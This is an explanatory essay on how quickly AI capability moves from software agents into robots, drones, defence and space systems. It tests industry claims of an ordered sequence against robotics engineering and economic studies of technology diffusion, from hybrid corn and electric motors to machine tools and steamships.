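# How fast AI capability spreads into robots, drones and other physical systems

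## The claim that AI spreads from software to machines

Between 2022 and 2026, the most visible progress in artificial intelligence (AI) was in software. Chatbots came first, followed by software agents, which take a goal, split it into steps and carry them out using other software, for instance by writing and running code. Both rely on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose language and multimodal models (those that handle images and sound as well as text) at a given date. Robots, driverless cars, drones and spacecraft also use AI, but they act on the physical world, where mistakes can cause damage that software can't undo. Many people in technology and finance expect the gains in software to reach these machines next, one field after another. The speed of that spread affects how much time factories, armies and regulators have to prepare.

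The strong form of this expectation, the sequence claim, is that AI capability reaches software agents first, then robots, drones, defence and space in turn. Capability means what a system can do in a test or demonstration, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Deployment means regular use for paid or operational work outside a trial, and diffusion means the spread of a technology among its possible users. Two people can disagree about the sequence claim just because one means capability and the other means deployment.

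### Who makes the claim

The best-known version comes from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, in his January 2025 keynote at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. He described AI's development in four stages. Perception AI, which recognises images and sounds, took off in 2012 with the image-recognition network AlexNet. Generative AI produces text and pictures. He said the industry was on the cusp of agentic AI, "and then the next phase…physical AI" (Kinney, 2025, *NVIDIA charts a course from agentic AI to physical AI*). NVIDIA's *CES 2025 Highlights Deck* (2025) lists the stages in the same order.

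Huang also told the CES audience that "the ChatGPT moment for general robotics is just around the corner". A year later he was using the phrase for physical AI as a whole, according to Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026), which reported that Nvidia's own test of a robotaxi service was due in 2027. In March 2026 he announced that the ChatGPT moment of self-driving cars "has arrived" (NVIDIA transcript, 2026). At the shareholder meeting that June he said that agentic AI had arrived (Sina, *英伟达黄仁勋：AI工厂时代来临，智能体重塑计算格局*, 2026) and called physical AI the next wave of growth (Sina, *黄仁勋称物理AI是下一波增长浪潮*, 2026). By his account, then, one part of physical AI had arrived by March, but in June he still placed physical AI as a whole in the future. Huang gave no measure for any of these moments, so his claims are hard to check.

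His March speech also covered space ("we're going to space"), but he was talking about computers. Nvidia chips already process images aboard satellites, and the company wants data centres in orbit. In December 2026 it presented Kyber Galaxy, an orbital computing system it designed with the rocket company SpaceX and plans to launch in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*. 杨 (2026), in *英伟达在华盛顿GTC发布多项突破*, cautions that it is a reference design and a joint project, with no commercial service yet. A data centre in orbit extends the market for chips but is poor evidence that AI has learned to fly a spacecraft.

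Most of the remaining links between software and machines come from investors. A report by the investment firm BOND traces autonomy from road vehicles to defence, citing the arms maker Anduril's autonomous drones. According to the newsletter Wealthy Retirement, many believe AI-enabled defence infrastructure is the next phase of the technology boom. In a June 2026 market commentary, the bank PNC (2026) connected SpaceX's satellite network with the use of AI in remote, industrial and defence settings. Milken Institute's *AI Gets Physical* (2026), from the programme of an investors' forum, gives the plainest two-step version, in which a first wave changed how people create, search and communicate, and the next is changing the physical economy.

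The full chain from software to space therefore combines claims from people describing different markets, most of whom have chips, funds or subscriptions to sell. They may still be right, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are.

### Three claims that can come apart

Three separate propositions sit inside the sequence claim.

- **Order:** AI gains reach the fields in the stated order.
- **Coupling:** each step depends on the one before, so that a better general-purpose model makes a physical system better.
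- **Shrinking lags:** the delay between a gain in software and its use in machines is getting shorter.

Order could hold without coupling if robots are simply the harder problem and their builders solve it later with methods not based on language models. Coupling could hold without order if one new model improved coding agents and drones in the same month. Cheaper batteries could shorten the lags even if neither of the other two propositions were true. The order proposition can only concern gains from recent general-purpose AI, because factory arms, military drones and planetary rovers were at work long before the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

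Nvidia's executives assert coupling most openly. At the Computex trade fair in June 2026, Huang tied the cloud, the personal computer, the car and the humanoid robot to a single agentic blueprint (James, 2026, *Jensen Huang says 'every edge device will become autonomous'*). Deepu Talla, who runs the company's robotics division, went further in Seoul on 9 November 2026, claiming both coupling and shrinking lags. He said rapid progress in agentic AI would speed up both the development of robots and their introduction on site (HeadTopics, 2026, *엔비디아, 서울 AI 데이 2026서 피지컬 AI와 로봇 생태계 비전 발표*). ETF Trends, which writes for the fund industry, extends the claim to every "innovation leap".

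VerWey (2026) argues for the same view more carefully in *Physical AI*, a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He describes a possible feedback loop in which better models improve robots, and the improved prospects attract investment. Firms use the money to build hardware at scale, and better hardware collects better data for the next models. He writes that this could, in theory, give robotics something like Moore's law, the long, steady improvement of computer chips at falling cost.

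VerWey also raises the main objection, which is that batteries, motors and sensors improve far more slowly than software. Every robot company follows its own design, so component makers sell small batches of many different parts and earn too little to reinvest. Slow hardware progress limits the speed of the whole loop, but how much is an open question. VerWey cites financial analysts who find only a few humanoid components that industry cannot yet mass-produce, including touch sensors and one type of precision screw.

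### Three lags and how they add up

The time between a capability appearing in a model and its wide use in machines has three parts. The adaptation lag lasts until the capability is demonstrated on a machine. The service lag lasts from that demonstration until the first regular service without a human operator. The spread lag lasts from then until wide use.

In an invented example, a model can first identify in January 2027, from a photograph of a cluttered shelf, which box to lift so that nothing falls. Eighteen months later, a laboratory shows a robot arm doing it. Four years after that, one warehouse runs such arms every night with nobody at the controls, and it takes another nine years for half of all warehouses to have them. Wide use therefore arrives in mid-2041, after 14.5 years. If better software halved the 18-month adaptation lag, wide use would come nine months sooner, shortening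 the total by about 5 per cent.

Company announcements tend to be about the short first part. In December 2026, for example, Nvidia claimed that its humanoid-robot model GR00T 2 needs only five demonstrations of a task to reach a 95 per cent success rate, according to IT之家's *机器人上岗倒计时*. If independent tests confirm the figure, it would matter for adaptation, but how long a factory then takes to trust the robot would still be unknown.

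The invented example also shows that which machine comes first depends on the milestone used. Suppose the same ability takes 30 months to reach a drone that tidies high shelves, but the drone enters service only a year after its demonstration. The arm is then demonstrated a year before the drone but enters service two years after it.

### How a robot works

A robot senses its surroundings, decides what to do and moves. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) lists a robot's parts as sensors, a control system that uses their readings to choose actions, actuators (the motors and grippers that produce movement), a structure and a power source. The review also includes real-time computing, which guarantees a response within a fixed time, so that a robot arm stops when a person steps close.

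The parts of a robot's control system work at different speeds. If a robot is putting a wet glass on a rack, it has to plan how to find the glass, then the rack, then a free slot. This planning needs a new decision every few seconds and can tolerate a pause. Cameras typically deliver tens of images a second. The motor loop, which compares the position and force at each joint with the intended values and corrects them, typically runs hundreds of times a second or more. It has to be this fast because a glass that slips at counter height hits the floor in under half a second. A large model that takes two seconds to answer can plan this job but is too slow to control the grip. Many designs therefore use a large, slow model for planning and small, fast programs for motor control. In these designs, a better frontier model may improve the planning without improving the grip.

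In robotics, a policy is a trained program that turns sensor readings into movements. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a model of images and text, and it turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Huang explained at CES that tokens, the small units in which a language model produces its output, can stand for actions instead of words when the prompt tells a robot to pick up a box. A VLA is the most direct route for AI advances to spread from software to robots, because it inherits some of the underlying model's information about, for example, what a glass looks like and where people put glasses. However, text and pictures contain little information about how hard to squeeze a glass.

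That knowledge has to come from robots, and much of it comes through teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. Companies use teleoperation to get work done and to record training data, but the recordings are scarce. Stanford University's review compares the 15 trillion tokens behind Llama, a language model from Meta, with about one million episodes in the largest robot collection it lists and 92,000 in another. An episode covers a whole task, including everything the robot saw and did, so the units do not match, but the difference in scale is still clear. Simulation is cheaper but often misses how messy real places are. Teleoperation also makes demonstrations harder to interpret, since a video of a robot folding laundry may show a remote operator's skill rather than the robot's.

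Definitions of "robot" differ. The International Federation of Robotics, whose statistics VerWey uses, excludes drones and driverless cars, while Stanford University's review includes both. A count of robots can therefore omit two of the fields where the claim that AI spreads from software to machines most needs testing.

### Moravec's paradox

Decades before ChatGPT, roboticists had a reason to expect AI to advance in software before it did in machines. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky said much the same in the 1980s, and the observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

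Moravec's explanation was that natural selection worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because brains are badly suited to it. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he compared calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which are far easier to make in a shallow pan. According to the essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, people strain to process one digit a second with tens of billions of neurons, a job that a computer does with a handful of switches. But serious analysis of a single image took hours on early computers that ran a million instructions a second.

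Moravec thought the gap would close. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he compared the best robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates and expected a thousandfold rise in computing power to make reptile-like machines possible. In the later *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalled estimating the whole human brain at 10 trillion operations a second and forecasting that a $10,000 computer would reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030.

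Computers have since reached the power Moravec called for. In January 2025 NVIDIA (2025) rated a new graphics card for gamers at 3,352 trillion AI operations a second, more than 300 times his figure, although these operations are simpler than the ones he counted. Robots have not kept pace. VerWey writes that humanoids in 2026 can finish a half marathon but struggle to find their own way down a street and cannot do tasks that require dexterity. Computing power was therefore not the only obstacle, and the shortage of robot data and the slow progress of hardware are likelier explanations for the remaining limitations.

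The paradox supports the part of the sequence claim that puts software before robots. But it also gives a reason to doubt coupling, because if reasoning and movement are such different problems, better reasoning need not lead to better movement. Nor does it give a reason to place drones after robots, since a drone in open air doesn't have to handle objects, which is the hardest task for robots.

### What each kind of evidence can test

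Controlled experiments are the best way to test whether advances in AI models improve robot performance. Researchers keep the robot and the task fixed, swap the model and see whether performance changes. They usually do this in laboratories, so the results provide little evidence about how well robots work in everyday use or how widely they spread.

Measured rates of progress, such as scores on the same test over several years, can help show whether software gains a capability before machines do. With dated results for both, they can also show whether the adaptation lag is shrinking. They cannot establish coupling, because software and machines may both be improving as a result of the same chips and money.

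Counts of deployed machines test whether deployment follows the claimed order, from software to machines. A long enough series of counts also gives the service and spread lags. Counts rarely show which model a machine runs or how often a person takes over remotely.

Historical studies cover many decades of lags in the spread of technologies, including general-purpose technologies, which are used across many industries, improve over time and prompt further inventions in those industries. These studies can show whether lags shortened in the past and by how much. Applying their findings to AI assumes that it follows the older pattern.

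Forecasts record what people expect, and many growth models assume coupling, so a new forecast doesn't test any of the three propositions. It can be proved wrong later only if it gives a date and a number.

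## What studies of past technologies show about adoption lags

Economists have measured how new technologies spread since the 1950s, and their standard curve comes from a study of seed. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, took the share of American corn land that farmers planted with hybrid seed, a higher-yielding cross between inbred lines, and fitted a logistic curve to each state and district. The curve looks like a stretched S. Use grows slowly at first, fastest at the halfway point, and slowly again as it nears a ceiling. The formula is

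Y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

where Y is the share using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling, b is the growth rate and a fixes the position of the curve in time.

With a growth rate of b, use takes 4.39/b years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling (4.39 is twice the natural logarithm of 9). That is 8.8 years with a growth rate of 0.5 a year, and 22 years with 0.2. Well below the ceiling, use grows by a nearly constant percentage each year, whether the ceiling is a fifth of all possible users or all of them. A few years of fast growth in robot sales therefore can't show where sales will level off.

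Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, used the starting date, growth rate and ceiling of adoption to explain why regions differed. Parts of Iowa had a tenth of their corn land under hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. The South lagged because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality and seed companies went first to the places where they expected the most profit, not because southern farmers were especially stubborn. Much of the twelve-year gap resembles the adaptation lag in robotics, where a method exists but somebody still has to make it work for a particular job.

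Once good hybrid corn seed was on sale, farmers switched fastest where it was most profitable. Hybrids outyielded the old varieties by roughly 15 to 20 per cent almost everywhere, so the gain in bushels per acre was larger on rich land than on poor land. Profit also explains why adoption levelled off at different shares of corn land. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but only about 30 to 60 per cent in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where adoption had levelled off.

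### Two explanations for one curve

Griliches did not formally explain why a profitable seed took years to spread among farmers who could already buy it. Edwin Mansfield, who studied industrial equipment, proposed in 1961 that firms learn about a new technique from those that already use it. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, sets out the reasoning. If a share P of firms has adopted and firms meet at random, the chance that a meeting pairs an adopter with a non-adopter is proportional to P(1 − P). If a fixed fraction of those meetings leads to a new adoption, P grows at the rate nP(1 − P), where n is a constant, and follows a logistic curve with growth rate n. Spread is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and it slows again at the end because few non-adopters remain.

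David's own explanation was that farms differed in size. In the 1960s he studied the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine that saved harvest labour but cost the same whatever the farm's size, so it paid for itself only above a certain acreage. Large farms bought it first, and smaller ones followed as labour became more expensive relative to the machine and as its inventor, Cyrus McCormick, improved the original design. By this account, adoption would have been gradual even if every farmer had known all about reapers from the start.

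This threshold account can produce the same curve. It does so if the break-even farm size falls at a constant annual rate λ and farm sizes follow a log-logistic distribution, with many small farms and a long tail of large ones. The share of farms above the break-even size then follows a logistic curve with growth rate λγ, where γ is the distribution's shape parameter and is higher when farms are more similar in size. If the break-even size falls by about 10 per cent a year and γ is 2, the growth rate is 0.2, and the share takes 22 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent.

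We can't tell from the shape of an adoption curve which mechanism produced it, and for robots the difference matters. If firms hold back because they haven't seen a robot work, demonstrations will speed adoption. If they hold back because a robot costs more than it saves, a better AI model helps only as far as it makes the robot cheaper to set up or more useful. Griliches (1998), in *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*, calls the choice between a learning process and an equilibrium largely a semantic issue, and stresses that economic incentives influence the spread either way. He also recalls that he was not entirely happy with a curve driven by time alone, and that an appendix to his thesis explored a model driven by profitability, rising quality and falling price.

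Fast progress can also slow adoption by raising the threshold for buying, because a buyer who expects a better or cheaper machine next year gains by waiting. In a model that David built with Trond Olsen, a firm should buy once the yearly profit from the machine exceeds the interest on its price plus the expected yearly fall in that price. With interest at 5 per cent, a hypothetical $100,000 robot would have to earn $5,000 a year to be worth buying now if its price were stable, and $25,000 if equivalent robots were getting 20 per cent cheaper each year. Wear and repairs, which this calculation ignores, would raise both figures.

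### Measuring lags across countries

The studies of corn and reapers each cover one technology in one country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) looked for a general pattern across 15 technologies and 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. The technologies ranged from steamships and railways to mobile phones, MRI scanners and the internet.

One study estimates when a technology arrived in a country from the shape of its later use. Its model treats a technology as a series of improving versions, each of which adds less than the one before. Adjusted for economic growth, use therefore rises steeply soon after arrival and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep must have started recently. For steam and motor ships, the estimated starting dates are 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first American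 steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the American lag was 25 years.

The 2008 estimates of the lag averaged 47 years but varied widely, with a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39. Comin and Hobijn (2010) revised the average to 45 in the published version. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, technologies invented ten years later had lags 4.3 years shorter. The trend was almost as steep before 1950 as after it, so digital technology can't be the only cause.

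This is good evidence that lags have shortened, but the individual figures are rough. Comin and Hobijn discarded about a third of their estimates, mostly because they implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. They also treated each country's lag for a given technology as constant. Yet Comin and Hobijn (2010) argue in *Technology Diffusion and Postwar Growth* that the countries that caught up most with the United States after the Second World War sped up their adoption of new technologies.

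The 45-year average runs from a technology's invention to its first use in a country. It covers the whole period before first service and, for most countries, part of the spread that follows. It therefore doesn't match any one of the adaptation, service and spread lags.

In 2026 three economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization extended the exercise to 31 technologies and 139 countries. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, put the average lag at 41 years and found that it shrinks by about 1.1 per cent for each later year of invention. At that rate it halves roughly every 62 years. In advanced economies, where most robots are likely to go first, the decline is only 0.68 per cent a year, and halving takes about a century. Some of the averages from Fink and colleagues are:

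| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag (years) | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 38 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 73 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 60 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 35 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 71 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 63 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 21 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 43 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 32 |

Electric cars, phones and computers all have an invention date of 1973 in the table, but the adoption lag for electric cars was more than twice as long as for the other two. That fits the idea that AI will reach software well before heavy machines. However, the starting dates aren't comparable across the whole table. The lag for electric cars is measured from a General Motors prototype, whereas the lag for 4G is measured from the first commercial service, in Norway, and so leaves out development before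 launch. The 4G data also count people within range of a network, whether or not they use it. Fink and colleagues report that lags fell much faster, by 5.7 per cent a year, for technologies invented after 1990. That result rests on three generations of mobile network, so it is weak evidence about robots.

### Arrival and depth of use

A country can have a technology but use little of it. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, therefore separate the date a technology arrives from how much it is used. They start from a common curve of each technology's use over time. Later arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, and lower use shifts it down.

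Over two centuries, the delay between a technology's arrival in rich countries and in poor ones shrank, but the gap in how intensively they used it widened. Comin and Mestieri attribute the growing income gap of the twentieth century to this difference in intensity of use. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use the average technology about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones. The figure is about 24 per cent for cars but 135 per cent for 4G, partly because many poorer countries skipped landlines.

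Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic S-curve when the measure includes how much each adopter uses them. The same problem will affect any count of robots. The share of warehouses with at least one robot measures only their arrival, so it can approach 100 per cent while people still do nearly all the lifting.

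### Electric motors and farm tractors

Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes the long lag between the arrival of electric power and its widespread use in factories. Thomas Edison's companies opened central power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

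In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners stacked the work on several floors to keep the shafts short. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts, which brought modest savings. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. The factory could then spread out on one floor, with the machines in the order of the work, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new building, and the old ones were still profitable. The productivity gains arrived mainly in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

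A better motor would not have shortened the delay in electrification by much. If robots need new floors, fences and conveyor lines, they face a similar delay. Companies that build humanoid robots hope to avoid it, because a machine with human proportions could work in a building laid out for people. If they succeed, the history of electrification will overstate how long robots take to spread.

Tractors spread slowly even though they required no new factory. About 4 per cent of US farms had tractors in 1920 and 23 per cent in 1940, according to the farm census. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri argue that farmers had good reason to wait, because tractors kept improving between 1910 and 1960 and, more importantly, because the extensive labour needed to work with horses was cheap until wages rose. In their model, fully informed farmers who buy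 a tractor as soon as it is profitable still adopt about as slowly as real American farmers did.

In *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (2018), Daniel Gross shows that early tractors suited a narrow set of jobs, such as ploughing and pulling harvesters through wheat, and spread quickly for those jobs. They were little use for cultivating between rows of growing corn until manufacturers brought out general-purpose models in the 1920s, with higher clearance and a different arrangement of wheels. Adoption across the whole country looks slow partly because tractors spread quickly in wheat farming but only later in corn farming.

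Both explanations can be true, since a wider range of jobs also makes a tractor more profitable. But they suggest different things to watch in robotics. In Manuelli and Seshadri's explanation, the speed of adoption depends on wages and machine quality, while in Gross's it depends on how many jobs one machine can do, which is where general-purpose AI is supposed to help most.

International estimates for tractors are less informative. Fink and colleagues give an average lag of 65 years, but their median, 90th percentile and 99th percentile are all 69 years, which puts adoption in 1961. Their figures for fertiliser also cluster at 1961. This probably reflects a limit in the data, since so many countries are unlikely to have started using either technology in the same year.

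### The first industrial robots

Industrial robots are a closer precedent. In *Robots and the Imitation Process*, Mansfield (1990) treated them like other factory equipment and applied his 1961 model to their spread in Japan and the United States. Economists had already used the model for dozens of innovations, from diesel locomotives to numerically controlled machine tools.

The first country to have a capability is not necessarily the first to deploy it widely. An American company installed the first industrial robot at a General Motors plant in 1961, but Japan became the leading user. Mansfield found in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* that Japan's advantage in robotics seemed to be larger at stages closer to the market than in research and development. Across industries, Japanese firms introducing a new product also emphasized tooling, equipment and manufacturing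 facilities more than American firms did, and marketing start-up less.

Robot adoption in other large market economies followed curves very similar in shape to Japan's, about 4.4 to 7.8 years later. Japan's electronics industry used many robots for assembly, while the typical robot elsewhere welded cars. Within Japan, large firms were ahead of small ones in adopting robots, as the threshold account predicts for a machine with a high fixed cost.

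Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopt a technology faster if they have already adopted its predecessors, and that education, openness to trade and type of government also matter. Factories with many conventional robots could therefore have a head start with AI-controlled ones. But their owners, like the owners of steam-powered mills, have working equipment that they may be in no hurry to scrap.

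### General-purpose technologies

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg offer a theory of why such delays are common in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995). A general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine, the electric motor or the semiconductor, owes much of its effect to the further inventions it prompts. A better chip raises the return on designing a new machine around it, and each new machine enlarges the market for chips, which pays for the next improvement. VerWey describes a version of this feedback loop for robots.

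The loop between better chips and new uses for them tends to run too slowly, because nobody in it collects the full benefit of their own investment. A chip maker can't charge for all the value its customers create, so it invests less than would be best for everyone. A robot maker that develops a new use enlarges the market for chips, but the better chips that follow also help its rivals. Each side therefore has a reason to wait for the other to invest. A large buyer that commits early can end the wait, as the American military did for semiconductors.

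The theory supports a limited link between AI progress and progress in robots. Better AI models give robot makers a stronger reason to invest, but the robots improve only after someone has done the complementary work on hands, sensors, safety systems and factory layouts. The theory doesn't predict when that work will happen, and it allows several fields to start at once, so it doesn't predict that drones will follow robots or that space will come last.

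### Will institutions set the pace for AI?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in methods, the development of products from those methods, the decision to use the products, and the reorganisation of work and law around them. Methods can improve in months, but organisations and institutions change slowly, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, because users and regulators want proof of safety first.

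Early adoption figures can overstate how much people use a technology. A 2024 American survey found that about 40 per cent of adults had used generative AI, but that time spent using it made up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all work hours.

Critics answer that the early spread of generative AI was still extraordinary. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States accounted for more than 70 per cent of global traffic to generative AI at launch and about 25 per cent a month later. By mid-2023 ChatGPT alone had roughly 500 million users a month. These figures show that a technology can now cross borders almost at once if people need only a browser to use it, whereas a robot has to be built, paid for, shipped and installed.

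The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a more fundamental objection in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argues that people in cautious professions already use chatbots without waiting for their institutions, and that sufficiently advanced AI could do much of the work of fitting itself into an organisation. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argued in a December 2025 essay that uptake is slow mainly because AI still lacks necessary abilities. Companies hire people all the time, he argued, even though new employees are risky and need months of training, so an AI that could do the same job and read all the company's files in minutes should be easier to take on.

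Patel's reply is the most damaging because it explains slow adoption without appealing to institutions. Patel argues that adopting AI would not yet break even for most firms. If that is right, adoption could jump once models become reliable enough. For office software, this seems at least as plausible as Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but it is weaker for machines. A capable AI could write the control software for a new production line, but the owner would still have to buy the machines and find a time to stop the old line. In some industries, a safety authority would also have to approve the result. The history of electrification therefore remains relevant to machines, even if AI models improve much faster than motors did.

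### Failed technologies and help with adoption

All the long-run averages come from technologies that succeeded. Fink and colleagues chose ones that had spread widely in both rich and poor countries. Such data exclude technologies like supersonic passenger travel, which Concorde offered from 1976 to 2003 and no airliner has offered since. The averages therefore measure how long a technology took to spread, given that it did. It is not yet known whether humanoid robots will spread at all. Fink and colleagues also kept only 57 per cent of their country and technology pairs, because the estimates for the rest were implausible or imprecise.

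The second gap is that none of the technologies in these studies could do the work of its own adoption, as AI might. People had to teach farmers to drive tractors and redesign factories for electric motors. The internet comes closest, since it carried its own manuals and software updates, and its average lag of six years is among the shortest on record. An AI system might plan a warehouse layout, write the code that connects a robot to the stock system and train the staff. That would shorten the engineering part of the lag but leave the time for construction and approval mostly unchanged. To measure the effect, researchers would need yearly data on how many hours of engineering each new robot installation takes, which the historical datasets don't include.

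## How earlier techniques passed from one industry to another

Griliches and later economists measured how one technology spreads among its possible users. The sequence claim is about how a technique passes from the industry that first used it to others in a fixed order. The best-known example is machine tools (powered lathes, drills, milling machines and grinders that cut metal parts to shape). American gunmakers were among the first to use them in quantity, followed by makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars.

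### From guns to cars

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, explained how such different industries came to share their methods. Rifles and sewing machines have different uses, but both contain many small metal parts that have to fit together, so their makers all needed to turn, drill, mill and grind metal accurately and in large numbers. Rosenberg called this technological convergence. Because the same problems kept recurring, some firms could specialise in making the tools and sell what they worked out for one customer to the next.

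*Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* (Thomson, 2010) follows one of these firms, Brown and Sharpe of Rhode Island. Its founder, Joseph Brown, started with clocks and began mass-producing sewing machines in the late 1850s. During the Civil War, Frederick Howe, who ran a rifle factory, asked him to build turret lathes for making both rifles and sewing machines. A turret lathe carries several cutting tools on a revolving head, so a worker can make successive cuts without changing tools. Howe had developed the machine at an earlier armoury, and Brown improved it by making the turret revolve by itself. In the 1870s the head of the sewing-machine department, Henry Leland, persuaded Brown to build a machine for precision grinding. Bicycle makers later depended on grinding for their ball bearings, which needed hardened steel balls of identical size.

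Skilled workers also carried methods between firms. Thomson traced the careers of 106 prominent Brown and Sharpe employees and found that almost 70 per cent moved to other companies, including the car makers Cadillac and Packard. Leland later founded Cadillac. The sample overstates how often ordinary machinists moved, though, because it grew out of a list of 80 notable employees that the firm compiled for a company history.

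Rosenberg's notes give rough dates for the steps. The federal armoury at Harpers Ferry was shaping hot metal in dies by 1827, and sewing-machine makers were doing the same by 1856. In 1878 Albert Pope built his first bicycle in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Connecticut. By 1905 many firms that had made only bicycles in 1900 were mainly making cars. The step from firearms to sewing machines therefore took about 29 years, the step to bicycles about 22, and the step to cars about 27.

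Most of the time in these 25-year intervals passed before the next product existed or had a market. Pope didn't need two decades to adapt sewing-machine methods to bicycles, because he started in a factory that already used them. When demand for bicycles fell, their makers turned to cars within about five years. Adapting the methods was quick because the metalworking problems were already familiar. Extrapolating the 25-year interval would not have shown which industry came next.

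Techniques moved in both directions between older and newer industries. Turret lathes designed for bicycle wheel hubs later shaped parts for locomotives, a much older product. The gunmaker Remington solved the manufacturing problems of the typewriter. After 1900 car makers bought 25 to 30 per cent of all machine tools, and the stronger, more automatic machines they asked for were also useful to other industries. Techniques spread more through toolmakers that supplied many industries than in sequence from one industry to the next.

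Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, applies Rosenberg's analysis to computing and stresses the knowledge that builds up in a supplying industry. Developers of frontier models could build up similar knowledge for robots, drones and spacecraft, to the extent that those machines share problems. Recognising an object in a camera image is a shared problem, but a kitchen robot must also hold a wet glass without crushing it, which a satellite never needs to do.

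### Steam from mines to oceans

Steam power comes closer to an ordered sequence, because much of its spread depended on how much coal an engine burned for a given amount of work. The first practical steam pump, Thomas Savery's, could raise water by suction only about 20 feet, according to *The Early Diffusion of the Steam Engine in Britain, 1700–1800*. Thomas Newcomen's engine of the early 1710s overcame that limit but burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) gives this figure "per year", evidently a slip for "per hour". Coal mines could afford to run such an engine because they had the fuel on site.

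James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, cut coal consumption to 12.5 pounds per horsepower-hour, which made steam power affordable farther from coal mines. In the 1780s Watt adapted it to produce the smooth rotation that mills needed, instead of the up-and-down stroke used for pumping. British steam power still did not match water power until 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower.

High-pressure steam brought the next saving. Cornish tin mines adopted it early in the nineteenth century because coal was very expensive there. Textile mills had cheaper coal and waited until a better boiler arrived in the early 1840s. By mid-century the high-pressure engine needed about 5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. Crafts estimates that the yearly cost of one horsepower in a Lancashire mill fell from £20.4 in 1830 to £8 in 1870, while British steam power grew nearly thirteenfold.

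Railways don't fit this order. A locomotive has to carry its own engine, so its designers cared most about weight and used high-pressure steam to get enough power from a small engine. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, about a decade before high pressure made economic sense in ordinary cotton mills. The order also differed between countries. Rosenberg points out in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that before the Civil War, Americans used steam mainly for transport rather than manufacturing. American factories had good water power, and steam didn't become cheaper in most places until the 1850s.

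A steamship had to buy its coal and also give up cargo space to carry it. The first ships of the Cunard line burned 4.7 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, according to GG Archives' *The Compound Steamship Engine*, an 1896 text. At that rate, a hypothetical 1,000-horsepower ship on a 20-day voyage would need about 1,000 tons of coal. With the very high-pressure engines of the early twentieth century, which needed 2 pounds per horsepower-hour, it would burn about 430 tons and have room for nearly 580 more tons of cargo.

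Distance limited where steamships could compete with sailing ships. In 1865, steam was profitable for bulk cargo only on routes of up to about 3,000 miles, according to *Sail and Steam*. Engineers extended this range with the compound engine, which expands steam in a small high-pressure cylinder and then again in a larger one. Henning and Trace, in *Britain and the Motorship*, credit this engine as the main reason steam came to dominate long routes in the 1880s.

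The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, also helped steam replace sail. *Suez* (Jacks, Meissner and Wolf, 2024) reports that the canal halved the voyage from Liverpool to Mumbai when about 80 per cent of world shipping was still under sail. Sailing ships were unsuited to the canal and made up less than 0.2 per cent of its traffic between 1876 and 1886. The paper estimates that the cost of shipping by steam on the affected routes fell by 66 per cent between 1860 and 1890. By 1890 steam was cheaper than sail on average, even on routes that did not use the canal. These costs come from a model, but its results closely match recorded freight rates on the nine routes checked.

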